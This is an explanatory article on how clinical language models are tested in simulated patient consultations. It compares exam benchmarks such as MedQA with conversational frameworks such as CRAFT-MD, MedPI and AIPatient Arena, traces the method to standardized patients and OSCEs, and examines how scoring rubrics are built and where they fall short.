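# Evaluating clinical language models in simulated patient conversations

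## What is a conversational evaluation of a clinical language model?

A conversational evaluation is a test in which a language model plays the doctor or health adviser in a consultation with someone playing a patient, and is scored on how it handles the conversation. The model under test is called the clinical model, whether or not its developer trained it specially for medicine. General-purpose chatbots count because patients already use them to make sense of their symptoms. The patient is usually a simulated patient, which is a second language model instructed to play a given case. Some studies instead use a patient actor, a person trained to play the case consistently. Researchers built these tests because scores on written licensing exams, the older evidence of medical ability, don't measure most of what happens in a consultation.

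A consultation usually opens with a one-sentence complaint. The clinical model then has to find out when the symptoms began, what makes them worse, which medicines the person takes, and what conditions run in the family. It uses the answers to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and chooses further questions to separate the likely conditions from the dangerous ones. It then recommends a disposition, a level of care ranging from self-care at home to an ambulance, and explains the advice in words the person can understand. In a text conversation, the model cannot press on an abdomen or notice that someone looks grey, so nearly everything it learns depends on what it asks.

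### Why an exam question is not a consultation

The usual exam benchmark is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 English-language questions from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing examination. A typical question gives a case vignette (a short written description of a patient's history, symptoms and findings) and four possible answers. The best method they tried got 36.7% right, compared with 25% for guessing. In late September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the MedQA test questions. The models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, with Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first, and all fourteen exceeded the 60% pass mark for human candidates. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes MedQA as near its ceiling for the strongest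 models, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

One of the sample questions that Jin and colleagues print shows the limits of the format. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He and his girlfriend consistently use condoms, but "When asked about recent travel, he admits" to unprotected sex with someone he met on a trip to Cancun. The right answer is chlamydia. Arguably the hard part of the consultation was thinking to ask about travel after his answer about condoms seemed to make further questions about sex unnecessary, and the question writer did that for the candidate. The same paragraph also supplies the temperature, the urine tests and the negative culture. Shreya Johri, who co-led the work on an early conversational framework, CRAFT-MD, told Harvard Medical School that exam questions are written on the assumption that "all relevant information is presented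 clearly and concisely".

The answer options also help models answer correctly. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from MedQA and two other question sets, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is probably due to questions that make little sense without options. Another sample question from MedQA describes a man with progressive weakness and asks which item on the list is associated with the cause. The expected answer is a mutation in one particular gene, so a model that named a different true association would be marked wrong. Memorization seems to explain less than one might fear. The strongest models could reconstruct about one in four questions from the options alone, which suggests that those questions were in their training data, but their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct.

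Removing the answer options makes for a stricter test of recall, but the vignette still mentions the trip to Cancun, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would have asked about it.

Exams of this kind also tend to test models at the stage where they do best. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models during 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 written cases that moved in stages from the differential diagnosis to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models were strongest on the final diagnosis and weakest on the differential, where they often failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 80% of the questions. That figure needs some caution because a response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, which is presumably harder on a list than on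 a single diagnosis, and because the team left the models' optional reasoning settings off. Still, doctors decide what to ask next at the early stage, when several explanations remain open, and a question with one final answer mostly skips that stage.

### The parts of the test

Conversational frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but they share a design, and an invented case is the quickest way to show it.

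Someone first writes a case, such as one about a 66-year-old retired bus driver who has felt tired for two weeks. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. A month ago he started buying ibuprofen for a sore knee, and for the past four days his stools have been black. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and a blood thinner makes any bleeding worse, so the case file lists a probable bleed in the stomach or upper gut as the diagnosis and same-day emergency care as the correct disposition.

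The simulated patient receives this file along with instructions on how to talk and what to hold back. It should open by mentioning only the tiredness. It should mention the apixaban if the clinical model asks about medicines, the ibuprofen only if asked about things bought without a prescription, and the black stools only if asked about bowels or bleeding. This is fair because many people don't think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine, or see what their stools have to do with being tired. The clinical model receives none of the file and is told little more than to act as a doctor in a text consultation.

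The two models then exchange messages. The bus driver writes that he has been worn out for a couple of weeks. The clinical model sympathizes and asks how he is sleeping. Fine, he replies. Does he take any regular medicines? "Just a blood thinner, for my heart." It asks about his mood, which is all right. It then explains that tiredness has many causes, most of them minor, suggests a routine blood test with his own doctor in the next week or two, sets out plainly what the test would look for, and invites questions. He thanks it and the conversation ends. (Frameworks usually need a stopping rule as well; MedPI, which Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, introduced, cuts a conversation off at 50 messages.)

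What remains is a transcript, and a rater scores it against a rubric, a written marking scheme that sets out what to score and what each score means. Each separately scored quality is a dimension. On a scale from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary), the bus driver's consultation might come out like this:

- Clarity of explanation: 4. The advice was plain and well organized.
- History-taking: 2. The model asked about medicines, but the mention of a blood thinner should have led it to ask about bleeding and about other drugs.
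- Disposition: 1. A man who is probably bleeding internally came away with advice to wait a week or two.

The rater may be a clinician or a judge model, which is a language model that reads the transcript and assigns the scores. Either one also needs the case file, or at least a list of what the clinical model should have found out. The transcript shows a tired man with no other complaints who got courteous and fairly sensible advice. A rater with only the transcript could easily miss that the clinical model didn't ask the questions it should have.

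Language models are used in the supporting roles mainly to save people's time. According to Harvard Medical School, the CRAFT-MD team estimated that people would need about 500 hours to play the patients in 10,000 conversations and about 650 more to evaluate them. But using models in these roles adds a source of error. The clinical model gets credit for a history it never took if the simulated patient volunteers the black stools in its first message, and loses marks unfairly if the patient denies them when asked. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulated users typically need separate validation.

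McKinney and colleagues also describe a similar-looking design, in which a judge model scores replies to a fixed set of conversations. The earlier turns exist before the clinical model writes anything. Such a test can show how well a model answers a worried person, but whoever wrote the conversation chose the earlier questions and so did most of the history-taking.

### Where the method comes from

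Medical schools had the same difficulty with students long before anyone had it with software. During his training, Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, had noticed that almost nobody watched students examine a patient from beginning to end, so their errors could persist. He had also learned that real patients make unreliable examiners. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* describes a patient in a neurology board examination who disliked a hostile candidate and "fixed" him by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other.

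In 1963 Barrows coached Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a patient with multiple sclerosis. She learned to simulate paralysed legs, a particular pattern of lost sensation and a blind eye, as well as the anxiety of the real patient on whom Barrows had based the part. After each encounter she filled in a checklist of what the student had done. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson described the technique in 1964 as "the programmed patient". Medical schools around the country complained to Barrows's dean, and one comment on the debut ran "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School". *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* recounts the names the role has had since then, of which "standardized patient" is now the familiar one. Standardization makes the encounter an examination, because every student meets the same case and a difference in marks therefore depends more on the student and less on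 the patient.

The Objective Structured Clinical Examination, or OSCE, extended this control to the whole exam. Ronald Harden and colleagues published a first version in 1975, which Harden regarded as a preliminary report, according to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026). The old clinical exam had depended heavily on which patients and which two examiners a student drew. In the new format, students moved through a circuit of five-minute stations, where they might take a history at one and listen to a heart at another, while examiners ticked off items that a panel had agreed in advance. Students answered questions about their findings only at the following station and could not go back, so the questions could not hint at what to look for, as answer options can.

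In the 1975 format, the person playing a breathless patient worked from a short brief, written in the second person, that could serve as a prompt for a simulated patient today. It described a 23-year-old nurse who had had asthma since childhood and had never stayed in hospital before. Her general practitioner had given her an injection before this stay, and she had no cough or chest pain.

Gleeson, who worked with Harden in Dundee, dates the first exam under the new name to June 1977 and its first appearance in print to 1979. The format spread around the world. The US licensing examination, from which MedQA takes its English questions, once included a clinical skills test of twelve 15-minute encounters, but its organizers permanently dropped that test after the pandemic.

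Competency standards for trainees supplied the third ingredient, a list of things to score besides the diagnosis. In 1999 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programs, and the American Board of Medical Specialties settled on six general competencies. ACGME's *Milestones Guidebook* (2017) lists them as medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism, communication, practice-based learning, and systems-based practice, which means working well within the wider health system. Each specialty writes its own milestones under these headings, in five levels, as UConn Health's *Milestones* (2026) explains. Fajardo and colleagues mapped MedPI's dimensions to the ACGME competencies, but the fit can only be partial. Practice-based learning, for instance, concerns how a doctor improves over months and years, and a single transcript provides little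 evidence of that.

### Knowledge, conversation and outcome

George Miller's pyramid is a standard way for medical educators to separate different kinds of evidence. The pyramid, which *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) dates to 1989, has four levels of assessment: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". Written exams cover the two lower levels, simulation belongs to "shows how", and "does" means performance in the workplace. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) applies the same levels to language models. On this scale, MedQA falls in the lower half, and a conversational evaluation, however realistic, stops at "shows how". Even the top level describes the clinician's performance, not what happens to the patient.

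When reading a clinical model's score, it helps to ask whether it measures knowledge, conversation or outcome. In the bus driver's case, knowledge is whether the model can diagnose the bleed when one paragraph lists the apixaban, the ibuprofen and the black stools, which a current model very likely could. Conversation is whether it can get those facts from a man who mentions only that he is tired, and then give him clear and safe advice. Outcome is what he does next and how he fares. He might receive perfect advice to go to hospital at once and decide to see how he feels on Monday, or he might get the poor advice above and come to no harm because his wife hears about the stools and calls an ambulance.

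Knowledge and performance are somewhat correlated in human students. In the 1975 trial, the marks of the 33 students who took the structured exam correlated at 0.63 with their marks on a written multiple-choice paper, though the group was small. There is no particular reason to expect the same relation in a language model, because it reaches a high exam score in a very different way from a medical student.

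More published evidence covers clinical models' knowledge than their performance in practice. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks that had appeared by August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as mixed. Leading models of that time scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. It is plausible that models do worse on practice, but the size of the gap means little because the practice tests combined hard diagnostic puzzles, work inside electronic records and rubric-scored health conversations, each marked differently. Newer models have also since replaced those tested. Gong and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 761 evaluation studies, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. Not all of those studies provide evidence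 about outcomes, since a model can read a real patient's record without affecting what happens to the patient.

Measuring a model's effect on outcomes requires trials. McKinney and colleagues point out that the results researchers can confidently trace to the model tend to be modest, while the results that matter most, such as deaths, have many other causes. A score from simulated conversations is far cheaper to obtain, but its value as a substitute depends on its predictive validity, which is how well it predicts the outcome it stands in for. A rubric score of 4 for clarity means that a rater found the advice clear. Researchers would still need to study people like the bus driver to learn whether they understand such advice and act on it.

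## What changes when a model must question the patient itself?

A model that has to get the facts by questioning a patient usually reaches the right diagnosis less often than one that reads them in a vignette. Johri, Jeong and colleagues measured this difference in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (January 2025), using the Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine (CRAFT-MD). They tested models from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth studying because "worse in conversation" can mean several things, and CRAFT-MD separates some of them. Later teams have reused its cases and methods.

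### One case, four formats

The team assembled 2,000 vignettes covering 12 specialties. 1,800 were diagnostic questions from MedQA, and 100 were skin cases from an online question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the other 100, partly because models might have memorized the public cases. The clinical models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both in their November 2023 versions, and two small open-weight models, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b.

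The simulated patient received the vignette and instructions to answer in one sentence of lay language, reveal only what was asked, and invent no symptoms. The clinical model had to ask one short question at a time until it was "100% confident", and then name exactly one diagnosis. A judge model, also GPT-4, decided whether a free-text diagnosis matched the vignette's answer. The team ran each conversation five times.

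Every clinical model diagnosed the cases in four formats, with four answer choices and without any. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Format | What the model has when it diagnoses | With choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | The whole case in one paragraph | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | Its own interview with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Single-turn conversation | The patient's opening statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
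| Summarized conversation | The patient's answers from the interview, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

The choices appeared only after the interview was over. They could help GPT-4 recognize the answer, but they couldn't steer its questions.

When GPT-4 was given answer choices, its accuracy fell 19.3 points from the vignette to the conversation. It may have failed to obtain some of the facts, or it may have obtained them but failed to combine them across many short exchanges. The summarized format tests the second explanation by presenting the same answers as a vignette. Accuracy rose by only 4.2 points, so most of the loss must have another cause, most likely missing facts. The summaries may slightly understate the effect of scattered facts, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from the patient's lines alone, and a bare "no" is meaningless without the question.

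Comparison with the single-turn format, which gives the model only the patient's opening statement, shows how much asking questions helped. With answer choices, GPT-4 scored 52.0% from the opening statement, 62.7% after its interview, and 82.0% from the full vignette. Its questions therefore closed about a third of the gap between the opening-statement and full-vignette scores, and the proportion was similar without choices. The other models gained less from asking questions. GPT-3.5 improved by 3.2 points with choices, and Mistral-v2-7b scored 2.2 points lower after its interview than from the opening statement.

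Much of any conversational score therefore does not depend on the model's questioning. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in MediQ, another benchmark of clinical questioning, where a mid-sized model answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information. Reporting only final accuracy would credit that model with interviewing skill it may not have.

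Removing the answer choices lowered accuracy more than switching to conversation did. After an interview, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.7% with choices to 26.4% without them. Without choices, summarizing the conversation no longer made a significant difference. Part of the drop came from the loss of lucky guesses, and part came from problems with the cases.

### Checking the simulated patient and the judge

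Four dermatologists reviewed 180 of the conversations, 45 for each clinical model, all based on skin cases with a single most likely diagnosis. They found that the simulated patient answered accurately 99.995% of the time when the vignette covered the question. That rate implies one wrong answer in 20,000, and 180 short conversations can hardly contain that many answers, so it is safer to read the 99.995% as "almost never wrong". The answers were relevant and complete 94.25% of the time. The incomplete ones typically came when the clinical model had asked several things at once. Medical jargon appeared in 7.22% of the conversations, although every vignette contained some.

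The judge model agreed with the experts on 93.35% of diagnoses. Errors on roughly one diagnosis in fifteen could hardly explain GPT-4's 22-point drop without answer choices, unless they fell almost entirely on the conversations. The comparison can't rule that out, because it used diagnoses that the model had made from vignettes. The dermatologist also followed the same marking rule as the judge, so the high agreement shows that the judge applied the rule properly but not that the rule was fair.

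The same reviewers checked whether each clinical model had elicited all the relevant history, excluding examination findings and laboratory results. GPT-4 did so in 71.11% of its conversations, LLaMA-2-7b in 51.11%, GPT-3.5 in 31.11% and Mistral-v2-7b in 8.88%. These figures are rough because each model had only 45 conversations; GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 82%. Still, LLaMA-2-7b seems to have taken complete histories more often than GPT-3.5 while diagnosing much less accurately, which suggests that collecting facts and reasoning from them are partly separate abilities. GPT-4 had more trouble judging when to stop, and in nearly half of its conversations it stopped asking questions while an expert reading the transcript still couldn't settle on one most likely diagnosis.

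### How much of the gap belongs to the model?

A dermatologist reviewed the 217 skin vignettes from public sources and found that some had several possible diagnoses once the answer choices were removed. Narrowing these to one diagnosis required another symptom, a medication or an examination finding, so a defensible answer could score zero. When only the skin cases with a single possible answer were kept, accuracy without choices rose, but it was still higher for vignettes than for conversations.

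The marking rule was also strict. If the vignette's answer was lymphoma and the model said Hodgkin's lymphoma, the judge marked it wrong because the model might have chosen a subtype that the evidence didn't support. Naming two diagnoses also scored zero, although a doctor at the end of a text consultation would often keep two or three possibilities open, and many patients have more than one condition. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark built around patients with several conditions, criticizes clinical benchmarks for usually assuming a single diagnosis. For all these reasons, 26.4% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 would have been right in practice.

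Ambiguous cases can't explain everything, though. Dermatologists who worked through the skin vignettes got 86% right with answer choices and 87% without, so experts apparently didn't need the list, although they said they would have wanted a picture to be certain about many of the public cases. The study doesn't include a score for dermatologists who had to question the simulated patient themselves. Doctors would presumably lose some accuracy too if they had to ask one-line questions by text. Without knowing how much, it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's 19-point loss reflects a weakness of the model rather than the difficulty of the task.

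The team acknowledges that its simulated patient was unreliable outside the vignette and that this may have made the models look worse than they were. When asked about something the vignette didn't cover, the patient sometimes replied that it had no information and sometimes denied the symptom, which could mislead a model as badly as the bus driver denying his black stools. This would tend to most affect the models that ask the most searching questions, since they are likely to go beyond the vignette.

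An earlier version of the study suggests that examination findings also matter a lot. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines For Rigorous Evaluation of Clinical LLMs For Conversational Reasoning*, used 140 skin cases and gave the clinical model any examination findings after the interview, before it made its diagnosis. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 85.4%. With the findings alone and no history, it scored 74.7%. The later methods section doesn't describe this step for the 2,000 cases. If the team dropped it, part of the larger gap comes from findings that no layperson could have reported, however good the questions. The two versions used different cases, so the comparison is loose, but the size of GPT-4's drop seems to depend on the set-up, since it was 6.5 points in the earlier version and 19.3 in the later one.

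None of this overturns the main finding that all four models did worse in conversation than on vignettes, with and without answer choices. The pattern held across the 12 specialties, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test's design.

### What the team recommended

Johri and colleagues made ten recommendations based on the results. The central ones are to test diagnosis in realistic conversations, leave out the answer choices, and assess history-taking directly instead of inferring it from the diagnosis. They also recommend checking whether a model can combine facts from many exchanges, and giving it the images and test results that a doctor would have. However, a model may not use the images well. On 74 cases chosen because the diagnosis depended on an image, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did only slightly better with the image than without it, and the difference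 was not statistically significant.

Another recommendation is to repeat the tests with every new version of a model and to try different prompts. From the first to the second version of Mistral's small model, for example, accuracy on vignettes with choices rose by 19.6 points, while accuracy in conversation without choices fell by 1.5 points. Testing only on the exam questions would have missed that the new version was no better at diagnosing from an interview.

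The team recommended running most tests with simulated patients, which also avoids exposing real people to an unproven model, and having experts review a sample of the transcripts. It called for new public cases that cover more varied patients and contain enough detail to support a diagnosis without answer choices.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The best models of 2026 no longer lose much accuracy when they receive the facts piecemeal, at least on exam-style cases. Most of them still lose a lot when they have to find the facts themselves, though the loss varies widely with the model and the kind of case.

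*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 600 of CRAFT-MD's MedQA vignettes into pieces and gave them to the model turn by turn, so the model didn't have to ask for any facts. When the question and its answer choices came last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.2%, against 94.1% for the intact vignettes, and GPT-5-mini scored 95.0%, against 95.5%. When the question came first, both models tended to answer too soon, even when told to wait for enough information, and their first answers were right only 87.7% and 76.5% of the time. They had corrected most of these mistakes by the end, but a patient who acts on the first answer won't stay to give the remaining facts.

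The most informative test of the harder task, finding the facts, is from November 2026. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) split 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into what the patient could report, what the examinations and tests had shown, and the diagnosis. The clinical model starts from a one-sentence referral and has 50 turns, in which it can question a simulated patient and order tests. A separate program returns the documented test results. In the comparison format, the model receives all the same material at once.

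All seven models scored lower when they had to question the patient than when they were given the full case, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna had the highest score with the full case, 83.9%, but dropped to 47.4%. GLM 5.3 Flash dropped from 79.7% to 54.4%, which was the highest score among the models when they had to question the patient. These figures count partly correct diagnoses as successes.

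To find out where the loss arose, the team removed the diagnoses from GLM 5.3 Flash's transcripts and had each of the other models diagnose from what remained. Llama 4 Scout scored 23.6% with its own interviews and 48.0% with GLM's. GPT-6 Luna rose to 56.3%, about the same as GLM. So the weaker models were much better at reasoning from a decent interview than at conducting one. Even GLM's interviews left out a great deal, since GPT-6 Luna still scored more than 27 points lower with them than with the full case.

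Those losses are larger than GPT-4's in CRAFT-MD, but this doesn't show that models have got worse. The journal publishes unusual and difficult cases. A full case may also include a test result that nearly reveals the diagnosis, so the gap measures skill at ordering the right test as well as at questioning a patient. The seven models were also mostly smaller or cheaper ones, and none was among the strongest current models.

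A larger model has shown the same weakness. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases, chosen because it could solve them when it had all the information. When it had to request facts, it diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. A quarter of its requests were for something it already knew. Ling then gave GPT-5.5 the completed case, without the diagnosis, and asked it to rank the most useful facts. A fresh run that saw only the top three got 73.5% right. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model that has already worked out the disease can choose the facts that reveal it, while a model asking questions can't know in advance which answers will matter. Still, it shows that a few facts would usually have been enough, and that GPT-5.5 often requested others instead. In 64.6% of cases, six requests didn't uncover the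 fact it later ranked first.

Broader comparisons mostly show similar results. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 cases without answer choices. The models scored 13 to 39 points lower when they had to question the patient than when they were given the complete record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, fell from 63.5% to 24.7%. The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they covered only 10–37% of the items in the record, and most models usually ended the interview before they had to.

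*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by about 20% on average across ten models when they had to question the patient themselves, and GPT-5 was among those with substantial losses. The cases included CRAFT-MD's skin vignettes. CRAFT-MD's summarizing method still improved accuracy when Long, Bao and Wei tested it again. The models also collected a larger share of the relevant facts, so the method seems to have worked partly by keeping them focused on the interview.

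The main exception comes from *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more ordinary demands. It used 333 cases that clinicians wrote for the purpose, and compared a full consultation with a written intake form listing the complaint, history, medications and allergies. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in the consultation. DeepSeek-v4-pro did 34.5 points worse, falling from 63.9% to 29.4%, although the two models were not far apart on the form. Unlike in CRAFT-MD's comparison, the model could also order tests during the consultation, and their results weren't on the form. A good interviewer could therefore learn more than the form contained, which is closer to a real doctor's position than working from a vignette that already contains all the information.

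Results on the same cases suggest that models have improved over time. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached the right diagnosis in 66.4% of consultations, and Claude Opus 5, from 2026, in 90.7%. Opus 5 also raised about 90% of the topics the clinicians had marked as essential, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o. But Opus 5 met all of the clinicians' requirements for questions, tests, other actions and diagnosis in only 29.4% of cases. Most of that shortfall came from the tests and other actions. Opus 5 completed all the required ones in 44.1% of consultations, so it often reached the right diagnosis without doing everything the clinicians thought the patient needed.

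## Which qualities do the frameworks score?

Most newer frameworks score several qualities besides the diagnosis, but they differ over which ones. MedPI (January 2026) has 105 dimensions, AIPatient Arena (June 2026) has eight, and AutoMedic (December 2025) has four. How informative a rubric is depends not only on its length but also on whether the judge model is given the true case and whether the rubric includes an item for the mistake that would hurt the patient.

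### How the three teams built their rubrics

Fajardo and colleagues drew MedPI's dimensions from the ACGME competencies and OSCE marking forms, and fitted them to a grid of visits. The grid combines the reason for the visit, such as asthma, lupus or a pregnancy check, with what the patient wants from it: a diagnosis, treatment advice, medication advice, screening or lifestyle advice. The team filled 34 cells with patients. Of the 105 dimensions, 46 apply to every visit, including clarity, empathy and recognition of urgency. The other 59 each apply to one type of visit. A conversation therefore gets from 55 scores (for a screening visit) to 62 (for a visit about a diagnosis).

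Oddly, this division limits the drug-interaction dimension to medication-advice visits, which account for 90 of the 366 patients. If the bus driver came for a diagnosis, no dimension would specifically cover the interaction between his apixaban and his ibuprofen, although general dimensions such as safety would still apply.

MedPI's judge model receives the transcript, the definition of the dimension and a short written discussion of the conversation, but not the patient's record. The missing record hardly matters for a dimension such as repetition. But when the judge scores whether the clinical model recognized conditions that rule out a drug, it can check only the conditions that came up in the conversation.

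*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores consultations by deducting points for mistakes. Physicians and AI researchers agreed on eight dimensions, and experienced physicians listed typical failures under each one, with a fixed deduction for every failure. A consultation starts with 5 points per dimension. It loses half a point for a repeated question, and a whole point each for ignoring a patient's distress and for leaving out a critical part of the history. The total deduction for each kind of failure is capped.

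The cases come from the hospital records of 437 intensive-care patients, so each has a documented diagnosis and a list of the drugs the patient received. The clinical model may ask one question at a time for up to 15 turns. It then writes a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, a prescription with a reason for each drug, and a summary of the history. The judge model, GPT-5, scores the diagnosis, medication and summary using the record, and the other five dimensions using the conversation.

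Information coverage is one of those five, which is a little surprising. From the conversation alone, the judge can tell that the model never asked about allergies, but not that the patient withheld something about a subject that did come up. The bus driver's consultation would probably be marked as covering medicines because the model asked about them, even though it never found out about the ibuprofen.

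Niu and colleagues combine the eight scores into a weighted average. Diagnosis counts for 25%, medication safety for 20%, ethical conduct for 5%, and the other five dimensions for 10% each. They give ethics a low weight because they treat it as a minimum standard that every consultation should meet. After weighting, prescribing a drug that could harm the patient lowers the overall score by 0.10 points, the same as leaving a critical subject out of the history. A completely wrong diagnosis lowers it by 0.375 points.

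*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) turns existing exam questions into simulated patients, so it needs no specially written cases. After interviewing the patient, the clinical model answers the original question. Its CARE metric scores conversational efficiency and strategy, accuracy, robustness and empathy. Every score except empathy comes from counting and arithmetic.

The accuracy score is C × (C ÷ W), where C is the share of questions the model answers correctly after an interview and W is the share it answers correctly from the full written question. Multiplying by C ÷ W penalizes a model that loses accuracy in conversation. A model that gets 60% right after interviews and 80% right in writing scores 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. A model that gets 60% right both ways scores 0.60, although patients would get the right answer equally often from either model. If the first model's written accuracy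 rose and its interview accuracy stayed at 60%, its score would fall.

The efficiency score has a similar problem. A model scores 100 divided by its average number of words per turn for each correct answer, and zero for each wrong one. Oh and colleagues wanted to discourage models from sending a long checklist of questions at once, which real doctors rarely do. However, a model that is right 40% of the time in 25-word turns averages 1.6, the same as one that is right 80% of the time in 50-word turns. Adding a sentence of sympathy or explanation also lowers the score.

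The simulated patient rates the clinical model's empathy from 1 to 5 after the conversation. Robustness is the share of conversations without a breakdown, such as the model playing the patient's part or choosing an answer that isn't among the options. This measures whether the model can follow the rules of the simulation, not whether it can cope with a confused patient. Oh and colleagues don't combine the four scores, because the scales differ and the importance of each quality depends on what the model is for.

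### What each framework leaves out

The qualities fall roughly into six families:

| Family | MedPI | AIPatient Arena | AutoMedic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Quality of questions in all visits; full review of symptoms in diagnosis visits only | Questioning skills, coverage, handling of ambiguous answers | No separate score; affects accuracy |
| Reasoning | Clinical reasoning in all visits; differential and final diagnosis in diagnosis visits only | Information integration, diagnosis and reasoning | Accuracy |
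| Treatment safety | Safety, urgency and escalation in all visits; drug checks in some | Medication safety | None |
| Communication and empathy | Clarity, empathy, adaptability and others | Clarity of explanation; empathy counts under ethics | Empathy |
| Ethics | Autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm, fairness | Tone, bias, privacy | None |
| Efficiency | Conciseness, focus, repetition, pacing | No separate score; repeated questions lose marks | Words per turn, for correct answers only |

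AutoMedic's scoring has the largest gaps. Its accuracy score covers treatment only slightly, through the exam questions that ask about it. A model also loses no points for giving dangerous advice before it reaches the right answer.

For the bus driver, the most important mark is for disposition. Of the three frameworks, only MedPI scores this directly, through its dimensions for recognizing urgency and for sending patients to emergency care. But its judge model doesn't have his record, so it could easily give a good mark to advice to wait a week or two. AIPatient Arena's judge has the record and would mark the missed bleed as a wrong diagnosis, but the rubric has no deduction for the wrong disposition. Two models that missed the bleed could lose the same marks, even if one had told him to go to the emergency department just in case.

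### Anchors and percentages

MedPI uses a scale from 1 to 4 with behavioral anchors. A behavioral anchor is a description of what someone has to do to earn a particular mark, and its purpose is to stop one rater's 3 from being another rater's 2. One of MedPI's dimensions is whether the model asks clear, single, relevant questions in a logical order. Anchors for it might look like this (the wording is invented):

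- 1: Sends long lists of questions, or asks questions unrelated to the complaint.
- 2: Asks mostly relevant questions, but often several at once or in a confusing order.
- 3: Asks one clear question at a time, with occasional lapses.
- 4: Asks one clear question at a time, and each follows sensibly from the last answer.

A scale with an even number of levels has no neutral middle, so the judge has to decide whether the behavior reaches the standard for competence. A judge model may not need a description of every level. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that describing only the lowest and highest levels of a five-level scale, instead of all five, made little difference to the judge's consistency or its agreement with people. Removing the scoring criteria lowered that agreement.

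To report results as percentages, Fajardo and colleagues rescale each mark linearly:

normalized score = (score − 1) ÷ 3

MedPI subtracts 1 from each mark and divides by 3, so marks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Dividing by 4 without subtracting 1 would give the worst performance 25%. AutoMedic's empathy score is the average rating divided by 5, so it can't fall below 0.20. In one sample, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.852, an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. MedPI's method would convert that rating to 0.815.

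A MedPI score of 65% means that the model's average mark was 2.95, not that it did 65% of things correctly. The formula gives equal weight to the step from 1 to 2 and the step from 3 to 4, so a model that gets 1 half the time and 4 the other half scores 50%, the same as one that alternates between 2 and 3.

Comparing percentages across frameworks is even riskier. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. There is no obvious reason to expect ratings of medical transcripts to be less sensitive to the scale, though they may be.

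### What MedPI found

Fajardo and colleagues tested nine models with 366 simulated patients, running up to three conversations per model-patient pair and 7,097 in total. The models were GPT-5, o3, GPT OSS 120b, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, MedGemma and Llama 3.3 70b. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe that generation of models. The team averaged the scores within 29 categories, then within seven broader areas, and did not rank the models by a single total.

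The three OpenAI models scored highest in every area except communication. GPT-5 averaged 60–70% in core medical competence and in patient safety and care. That corresponds to marks between 2.8 and 3.1, so on average the judge rated it roughly competent. Llama 3.3 70b did much worse, with mostly 1s and 2s. All nine models scored fairly well on technical reliability, which includes staying consistent and not inventing facts.

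The qualities on which models scored lowest varied by developer. The OpenAI and Grok models scored 20% or less on conciseness, repetition, pacing and question management. The two Claude models scored 15% or less on all four dimensions of differential diagnosis: completeness, ranking, awareness of bias, and inclusion of rare but dangerous diseases. Llama 3.3 70b scored 10% or less on the same four, and MedGemma also scored very low on most of them.

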